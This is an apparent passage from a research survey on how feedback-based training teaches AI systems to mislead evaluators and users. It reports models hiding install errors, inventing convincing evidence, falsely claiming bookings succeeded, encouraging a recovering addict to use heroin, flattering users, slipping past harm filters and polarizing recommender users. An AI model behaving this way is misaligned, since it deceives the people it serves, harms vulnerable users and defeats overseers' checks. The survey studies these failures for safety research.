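In the paper's main example, an assistant has installed Nvidia's drivers and can now try to install CUDA. Counting from that point, success is worth 10, failure is worth −5 and stopping is worth 0. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way is worth −5 − r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes concealment.

A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, with no mention of CUDA. Let h be the probability that the evaluator, on seeing this log, gives to a hidden failure. The log then looks worth −h(5 + r), while a visible failure looks worth −5. Hiding errors therefore pays when

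h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the assistant learns to hide errors unless the evaluator is more than 83 percent sure that silence means concealment. If r is 5, the threshold is 50 percent. If r is 0, meaning the evaluator doesn't mind concealment in itself, the assistant learns to hide errors whenever the evaluator has any doubt that silence means concealment.

When r is 1 and the installation works half the time, the policies compare as follows:

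| Policy | Real value | Apparent value if h = 0.5 | Apparent value if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and log errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Stop | 0 | −3.0 | −5.4 |

At h = 0.5, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. At h = 0.9 it selects the right one.

The inaction test from the start of the report would not flag the hidden failure, because the evaluator sees the same log they would have seen if the assistant had done nothing, and so believes the same things. Lang and colleagues can detect the problem because their baseline is the best policy rather than inaction. The path test also flags it, as it flags human feedback in general.

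Suspicion can also make the assistant try an installation when it should stop. Suppose the installation works only 10 percent of the time, so the assistant should stop. With h = 0.9, the evaluator values stopping at −5.4 and trying while logging any errors at −3.5. The assistant makes the attempt just to show that it isn't hiding one, which is overjustification. A more trusting evaluator would not fix this. Hiding errors leaves the same log as stopping if the installation fails and a success message if it works, so it always looks better than stopping. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, RLHF does not lead to the right policy at any level of suspicion.

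In the second example, an assistant has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The ordinary installation logs only errors, so it logs nothing when it succeeds. A verbose option prints a long report that the evaluator would prefer not to read. Suppose success is worth 5, failure −1 and skipping the installation 0, the verbose report subtracts 1, and the installation works half the time. The quiet installation then has a true expected value of 2, and the verbose one 1.5.

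Let t be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a quiet success when they see no message about NumPy. Skipping the installation then looks worth 5t, and the verbose installation looks worth 1.5. The assistant therefore learns to be verbose if t is below 0.3, and to skip the installation and let the evaluator assume it succeeded if t is above 0.3. RLHF never selects the quiet installation, because it looks worth only 2.5t − 0.5, which is always less than skipping.

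The simulations covered many values of these beliefs and penalties. In every CUDA setting and all but four NumPy settings, the trained assistants switched policies where the formula predicted.

An evaluator who knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it would, on average, judge its behavior to be as good as it really was. But engineers usually collect comparisons before training changes the policy. If the assistant then starts hiding more errors, the reward model still reflects how suspicious evaluators were before the change.

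### Real evaluators with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence from real people. The researchers trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and one to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether the output came from before or after RLHF.

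These evaluators could in principle have checked everything, but they didn't have time. The researchers used two different reward models for the reading task. They had too little human feedback to train one for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
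|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540 before), so their errors were not due to a lack of effort.

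After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one case, both versions of a program were wrong. The later version passed 27 percent of the full set of tests and the earlier one 58 percent, but only the later version passed all the evaluator's own tests.

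This matches deceptive inflation, because the work looked better without being better. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF, since its reward only imitated human judgement. The models were also far less capable than today's, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

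The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code.

### Telling the algorithm what the evaluator sees

If false assumptions about what evaluators see cause the problem, one remedy is to correct them. Lang and colleagues put the belief matrix into the learning algorithm, so that it treats each choice as a judgement about what the evaluator thinks happened. They tested this on a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly, with a penalty of 1 for hidden errors or verbose reports:

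| Task | Evaluator's belief | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief matrix | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, works 50% of the time | h = 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, works 10% of the time | h = 0.9 | Tries anyway, logs errors | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy, works 50% of the time | t = 0.9 | Skips it | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, works 50% of the time | t = 0.1 | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly | Install quietly |

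The corrected algorithm found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none. The remaining failure comes from missing information. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the evaluator considers the two equally likely, their feedback reveals only the average value, which is 10. That average fits a value of 10 for each, but it also fits −90 for an ordinary success and 110 for a success with messages suppressed. A reward model that learns the second pair of values rewards the assistant for suppressing messages, even though the engineers described the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

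Lang and colleagues give a general description of this ambiguity. Even unlimited feedback and a correct belief matrix determine G only up to a constant and any element of

ker B ∩ im Γ

The first set, ker B, contains every adjustment to the values of sequences that averages to zero for every log under the evaluator's beliefs. The second, im Γ, contains every adjustment that can result from assigning a reward to each situation and adding up the rewards along a sequence. An adjustment in both sets changes none of the evaluator's choices but can change which policy is best. Both CUDA cases have this ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the success in the second case to luck.

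The NumPy task has no such ambiguity. A log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean a quiet success or a skipped installation, but the value of skipping can be worked out from situations that also appear in other, unambiguous sequences. If t is 0.1 and the log looks worth 0.5 more than skipping, then a quiet success must be worth 5 more than skipping.

Engineers would never know t exactly. But if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the belief matrix cause only proportionally small errors in the inferred values. For example, if t were really 0.1 and the engineers assumed 0.12, they would infer a value of about 4.2 instead of 5. The guarantee is weaker when the feedback contains little information about the quantity being inferred. If t were really 0.01 and they assumed 0.03, which is also off by 0.02, they would infer about 1.7 instead of 5.

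Correcting the model of the human can make the result worse when more than one value function fits the feedback. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of those value functions lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. They suggest approaches that rely less on modelling beliefs, such as combining cheap ratings based on partial information with expensive ratings based on full information, or letting evaluators question the AI about what they couldn't see.

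### Beliefs about features

A belief matrix for a real task would need a probability for every possible sequence of events, and no evaluator thinks in those terms. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace the sequences with features, such as whether a program is correct or fast. Their model distinguishes the features that a piece of work really has from those the evaluator believes it has. The evaluator's feedback depends on the believed features, and the real value depends on the true ones:

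feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature)

real value = Σ (true strength of feature) × (value of feature)

A well-known early failure of RLHF illustrates the benefit. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. An algorithm that accounted for their belief that the hand had grasped the ball could credit the approval to grasping rather than hovering.

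In an invented example, an evaluator gives 8 points to a program they believe is correct and fast, and 6 to one they believe is correct but slow, so speed must be worth 2 points. A program that is actually fast but wrong is worth 2, even if the evaluator believes it is correct and gives it 8. But if the evaluator saw only programs they believed were both correct and fast, or neither, their feedback would not show how many of the 8 points were for speed.

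Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about real value. This is guaranteed if the true features of every possible piece of work can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator has believed they saw. The evaluator can therefore misjudge some cases, as long as their beliefs vary enough and the algorithm has access to those beliefs.

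That last condition is hard to meet, since nobody has a full list of the features people care about. Lang and Forré show that a different model can replace the true one if it is complete and flexible enough to represent everything the true one can. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. The proposal is theoretical, and no experiment has yet tested it on real evaluators.

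### What evaluators believe about the world

Evaluators can see everything on the screen and still be wrong about how the world works. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested how much this matters in a randomized trial with 211 people, mostly students, who helped plan a route for an elf past a series of holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. All participants had the same goal, and none could learn from the result because they never saw the elf move.

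People who thought the ground was slippery favored longer routes. On maps that looked grassy, the change in perceived risk shifted people's feedback by 0.59 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.29 to 0.92). On icy maps, the shift was 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55). There was no significant difference between three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, correcting a route, and interrupting the elf to make it plan again.

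If people preferred a longer route because they wrongly thought the ground was slippery, a learner that assumed they knew it was safe would conclude that they liked long walks. Using corrections instead of comparisons would not solve this, and neither would an off switch, since someone with the same false belief would stop a good plan.

The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the participants' risk ratings didn't account for. Some people may have given the feedback they thought was expected, although Shaheen and colleagues had worded the instructions as a description of the ground and not as advice. A single rating on a five-point scale may also have missed part of what people believed. The instructions were much blunter than most real misunderstandings, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. Shaheen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Dandekar and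 colleagues, which found that people's preferences depend on what they believe an AI can do.

### Training people to fit the model

Designers can try to get people to match the algorithm's assumptions instead of changing the assumptions to match people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in three studies and two follow-ups in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In this approach the designers, rather than the AI, influence people, and they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

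The participants compared short stretches of a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. In one stretch the vehicle might collect a coin while heading the wrong way, and in another it might collect nothing but get closer to the destination. Someone who adds up the points so far will prefer the first stretch, while someone who judges by regret, which is how far each decision fell short of the best one, will prefer the second. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people add up the points, but the participants' unprompted choices fitted regret better.

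| What the researchers did | People per group | Moved people toward adding up points? | Moved people toward regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

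Displaying the figures worked, but it requires knowing the reward function that RLHF is supposed to learn. Teaching people is more practical, but in the second game, training them on regret had no measurable effect on their choices, perhaps because the calculation had tired them. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers a little toward adding up points. In a version of the game with random tunnels, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved people toward its intended model, and one moved them toward the other model.

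When people's answers agreed more closely with the assumed preference model, the algorithm usually learned a better reward function. However, when people learned to add up points and were tested in the same game, the algorithm did worse with their answers than with those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of that preference model, which can leave the reward function poorly determined.

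They also suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of judgement, since each contains information the other lacks. Adding up outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a bad decision. The two models differ little for chatbots that give a single answer, so this kind of training would matter more for long conversations and tasks with many steps.

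This kind of training changes how evaluators choose based on what they see, but it doesn't show them what the log leaves out. An evaluator who followed the assumed formula perfectly would still give a hidden CUDA failure the same score as stopping. Designers could instead train evaluators to be more suspicious of silent logs, which would help in the CUDA task when the installation is likely to work. In the NumPy task, that would only replace an assistant that skips the installation with one that prints an unwanted report.

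## A chatbot trained on its users' approval

RLHF usually uses ratings from paid raters, but a company can also collect reactions from its chatbot's users, for example with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These reactions are free and show what customers like. Training on them relies on a simple human model, in which a user's approval of a reply measures how much the reply benefits them, and does so equally well for every user.

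### Four kinds of conversation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns when that assumption is false. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations. Llama also played most of the users and rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10.

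In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, and the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The next round used the updated chatbot. Unlike ordinary RLHF, KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the feedback that companies get from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

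| Situation | What the chatbot learned | Average rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user is tempted by drugs, theft or violence and wants support for it | To encourage the user | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, which the user can't see | To say that the booking succeeded | 2.9 → 8.3 |
| Advice: a user is unsure whether to do something harmful | To play down the risks | 8.4 → 9.5 |
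| Politics: a user's question hints at their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views | 6.8 → 9.6 |

Before training, almost all of the chatbot's behavior was acceptable, apart from some of its advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. With users who rewarded such replies, practically every conversation on the most dangerous therapy topics eventually became harmful, according to the language model that judged them. When a chef who had survived a heroin overdose asked about taking a small hit before a food critic's visit, the chatbot called it a great idea. It also told a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medicine wouldn't make a huge difference.

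Each therapy and politics conversation had only one reply, so even a myopic system has an incentive to give replies like these. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but this didn't produce noticeably more harm because training became too unstable.

The therapy and advice settings differ in whether the user's harmful action tends to raise the chatbot's rating. In the therapy setting, the chef's rating depends on hearing encouragement, and would be the same if he never took the heroin. By Ward and colleagues' test of intention, his relapse would be a side effect, like the damage to the neighbor's car in the garage fire. In the advice setting, a simulated user who takes the harmful action comes back delighted and tends to rate the chatbot's next reply highly.

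### How two percent of users can be enough

Most people who tell a therapist about a drug problem don't want encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of simulated user in the therapy setting: "gameable" users, who approved of replies that supported the harmful behavior, and others who preferred good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behavior in those users and treated the rest properly.

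The ratings explain why:

| Policy | Gameable users | Other users | Average if 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Encourage everyone | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourage only gameable users, otherwise act like the original | 8.61 | 6.79 | 6.83 |

The first two rows come from the experiments, and the third combines them. If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, encouraging everyone would beat the original behavior only if more than about 55 percent of users were gameable. Below that share, the other users' disapproval would protect the gameable ones. Once the chatbot can tell them apart, encouraging the gameable users raises average approval, however few there are. The gain is less than a tenth of a point, so a company watching overall satisfaction would hardly notice it.

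In the main experiment, the chatbot could use notes about each user, much as commercial chatbots do with their memory feature. When the notes described an angry restaurant owner as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the chatbot helped him do that. When the notes described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him to yell at his staff and family more often.

In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes didn't mention gullibility, but the chatbot still learned to target people who liked red and spare those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with them. In the two hardest versions, the users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the chatbot had to rely on how users responded. About 75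 percent of its conversations with gameable users were harmful in these versions. So were 20 percent of its conversations with other users, because it couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart.

Paid raters offer some protection against this, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. It can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share, such as not having time to check an answer.

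### Adding safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that left the human model unchanged. They first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data, but it made the chatbot look safer on a test of how often a model produces toxic text. The original chatbot scored 12 percent on this test, and the one trained for therapy scored 18 percent. With safety data mixed in, the score fell to 4 percent, although the chatbot still encouraged harmful behavior in therapy conversations. The test also failed to flag the chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users, which scored 10 percent.

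The other remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, which often reduced harm but did not eliminate it. In the therapy and politics settings, one reason was that the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that more agreement earned higher ratings. It then produced replies that the filter would have blocked.

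In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the reward still came from the user's approval, so the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass to a film festival but wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter model often missed this tactic, even though it could see the failed booking and had instructions to look for hidden errors.

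Reading the chatbot's reasoning may not expose the problem either. The 2024 version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* examines the step-by-step reasoning of a chatbot trained with users of whom 10 percent were gameable. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

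These experiments show that ordinary training can teach a chatbot to give harmful replies that some users reward, even if it was first trained to avoid them. They don't show how many real people would reward such replies. The researchers told the simulated users how to react, made every booking fail, and made the harmful choices in the advice setting turn out well. Real users might get angry when they arrive at a restaurant with no reservation, or they might stop using the chatbot.

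Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users are gameable. Testing the idea on real people would mean deploying a chatbot that could give them dangerous advice. The researchers also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user reactions. One was an app from Chai Research, which has described training its chatbots for engagement. These cases fit the experimental results, but don't establish that the training caused them.

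### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A case at OpenAI is better documented. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

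The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. It also changed the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable replies. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it isn't possible to tell from this episode how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

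Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model because users had reacted well. The user trial could not have revealed the sycophancy, because it relied on the same assumption as the new reward signal. If people like flattery, both will favor a model that flatters.

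OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

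Measuring success over a longer period creates another problem, because a chatbot can change what people ask it to do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90 percent of routine requests. For difficult requests, the better model succeeds 70 percent of the time and the worse model 30 percent. The better model also writes more impressive routine emails, so most of its users move on to something difficult, while the worse model's users mostly stay with routine requests. Over two requests, the better model succeeds 81 percent of the time and the worse model 87 percent. Rewarding a chatbot for this success rate would give it an incentive to steer people toward easy tasks.

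### Steering people against their own views

Flattery gives people what they already like to hear. Changing their opinions is harder and may lower their approval. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with features like ChatGPT's and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided participants into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

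| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a specific proposal | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect on the overall opinion scale was statistically significant by the researchers' one-sided test, but the 1-point change was not.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the covert group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But the effect was also small among people who received the arguments, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a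 typical open one.

The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. Separately, Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot the opening messages of covert conversations again, with instructions to persuade openly. A reward model trained to predict people's preferences scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. Training on approval would therefore probably discourage a chatbot from openly trying to persuade its users.

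This limits one kind of influence but doesn't contradict the experiments with simulated users. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against people, whereas the one that Williams and colleagues trained on political questions learned to agree. The field experiment didn't test whether eight weeks of agreement would make people's views more extreme. Its researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and participants knew they might encounter persuasion. A company that trained a model to persuade, instead of only changing its instructions, might get a larger effect.

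### Asking again once the consequences are known

One way to improve the human model is to stop treating approval at the time as a measure of benefit and ask people later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare two kinds of judgement:

immediate rating = the value the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation

hindsight rating = the value of what actually happens next

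A chatbot can raise the rating a user gives right after a conversation by making the user too optimistic about the outcome. A user who rates the conversation after learning the outcome doesn't have to predict it, so false optimism doesn't help. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could hurt people, so reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) uses a language model to simulate what the user does and how it turns out. The rater then judges the conversation knowing that outcome. The simulation of the outcome may be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve it by lying.

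The main test used a shopping assistant. A user needs a product with a particular feature and wants the cheapest one that has it. The assistant has information on which of three products have the feature, but the user has to ask for it. Suppose two televisions have the right screen, at $1,400 and $1,750, and a third costs $1,000 but lacks it. Buying the $1,400 set is worth 1, buying the $1,750 set is worth 1,400/1,750 = 0.8, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying the wrong set is worth −1.

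Trained on immediate ratings from a simulated user, an assistant based on Llama-2-7B reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the real value of its users' choices fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings instead raised the real value to 0.18. The value was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, much weaker model simulated the outcomes.

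The researchers then had 200 people shop with an assistant trained in one of these two ways, this time based on Llama-3-8B:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

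Participants rated the two assistants almost the same at first, although one was misleading them. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Participants rated the two differently only after learning whether the product met their needs.

The training used simulated ratings. To check them, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to compare two shopping assistants in each of ten situations. The simulated preference matched the majority's in all ten. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a majority vote doesn't reveal the kind of minority that the therapy chatbot learned to exploit.

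Hindsight also has gaps, because in most of the experiments the rater learned only about the product the user had bought. One user needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant told the user that only the $950 one did. The user bought it and it worked as promised, so the rater had no way to see from the outcome that the cheaper one would have done. Evaluators have the same problem when they see only part of what an AI did.

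The wait also has to be long enough. Liang and colleagues give a bound on how far a comparison of two policies can be off if the rater sees only the first N steps of the consequences:

maximum error = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later step counts. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the total can be at most 10. After 10 steps the comparison could still be off by 3.1, but after 50 steps by less than 0.05. Choosing a product has consequences that a user can discover quickly. The transplant patient in the advice setting skipped a dose and reported feeling wonderful, so hindsight that stopped there would have rewarded the chatbot for its advice.

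Waiting longer wouldn't help if the chatbot had changed what the user wants. Hindsight corrects false beliefs about an outcome, but once exposure has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he would look back and approve of it.

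## Recommender systems and users whose tastes shift

Recommender systems get many chances to change what people want because they choose posts, videos or songs for the same person day after day. Companies usually reward these systems for engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that the systems have traditionally been myopic, but platforms increasingly train them for long-term engagement, usually with reinforcement learning.

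A system trained this way can gain by moving users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, even if its designers assumed that tastes were fixed. Suppose a user clicks on 40 percent of gardening posts and 10 percent of celebrity gossip. Five gossip posts in a row would get this user hooked, and they would then click on 70 percent of gossip. Over n posts, where n is at least five, the expected clicks are

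gardening only: 0.4n

gossip only: 0.5 + 0.7(n − 5) = 0.7n − 3

Gossip gets more clicks than gardening once n is above 10. Over 30 posts, gossip gets 18 clicks and gardening gets 12, although the reward has no term for tastes. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some tastes are worth more to a recommender: the platform may have more content for them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

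### Why a short horizon may not be enough

A recommender that counts fewer than ten posts has no incentive to get this user hooked, so designers might hope that a myopic system won't try to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested when myopic systems exploit such opportunities anyway.

Krueger and colleagues start with a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, but also by making its users easier to predict, either by altering their interests or by driving some of them away. The researchers call an incentive "hidden" if a learning algorithm behaves as if the incentive weren't there. They designed two very simple "unit tests" to find out what makes an algorithm start acting on a hidden incentive.

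In one test, the system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier to predict.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the system plays against its own previous choice:

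| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A myopic learner should therefore always defect. The designers don't want the learner to cooperate, because that means giving up reward now to change the situation later, as the recommender does when it shows gossip to a gardener.

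Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests, but they often failed when the researchers added an outer training loop called population-based training, which many engineers use to tune a system's settings. It trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and makes small random changes to the copies' settings.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why. A learner that cooperates with probability c has an average reward of 0.5c − 0.5 per round. Each learner's own training pushes c down, since it counts only the current round. But the outer loop compares learners with one another, and those with a higher c score better because they are more likely to have cooperated in the previous round. The loop copies them, so cooperation spreads through the population. Larger populations and more frequent copying made this more likely.

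The incentive can also return without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with a one-step horizon and no outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so its estimate for cooperating came mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher.

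The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner takes its place, and gains no advantage when the learners are compared. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, but cooperation remained as high as 20 percent with ten learners and copying after every round.

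The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender. There, showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, and the effects also occurred without population-based training, so the experiment shows only that this training can make them worse. It did so only when the recommender was more than 60 percent accurate, and at lower accuracy it led to less change.

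A company applies a similar kind of selection when it tests several versions of its recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. Each version may be myopic, but the company is comparing them on engagement over the whole month.

### Showing people what they dislike

Reinforcement learning with a long horizon gives a recommender a direct incentive to influence its users' opinions. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the term "user tampering" for a system's manipulation of people's opinions to get more engagement later. Their analysis uses the path test, and the path runs from recommendations through opinions to clicks, as in the earlier recommender example. Engineers can't remove the link from opinions to clicks by recording more of a user's behavior. For example, two students may click on the same three articles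 about campus politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photos. Their records are identical, but they will react differently to an article about national politics.

Kasirzadeh and Evans decide whether a system has learned to tamper by comparing its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting its effect on opinions.

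They then trained a Q-learning recommender on five simulated users. In each episode it made 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of the others. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent. This assumption simplified research findings that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

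With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the episode on left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them. For the remaining half it showed left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

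Polarizing users may have gained the recommender little. A crude alternative that recommended posts at random for the first ten and then stuck with the most successful source earned a similar total. It also showed some opposing posts by chance, so it too had some influence on users. Even so, the recommender settled on the polarizing strategy every time the researchers retrained it. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is highly abstract and say little about how tampering would look on a real platform.

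### Learning how tastes change

If the trouble comes from ignoring changes in taste, a designer can try to predict those changes before releasing a recommender. Carroll and colleagues developed a way to do this using records of what a platform showed people and what they chose.

Their model describes a user's current preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as another list, x. The item's value to the user is u·x, which is high when the two lists match. They assume that users are Boltzmann-rational, so the chance of choosing an item is

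P(x) ∝ (share of the feed taken up by x) × exp(b u·x)

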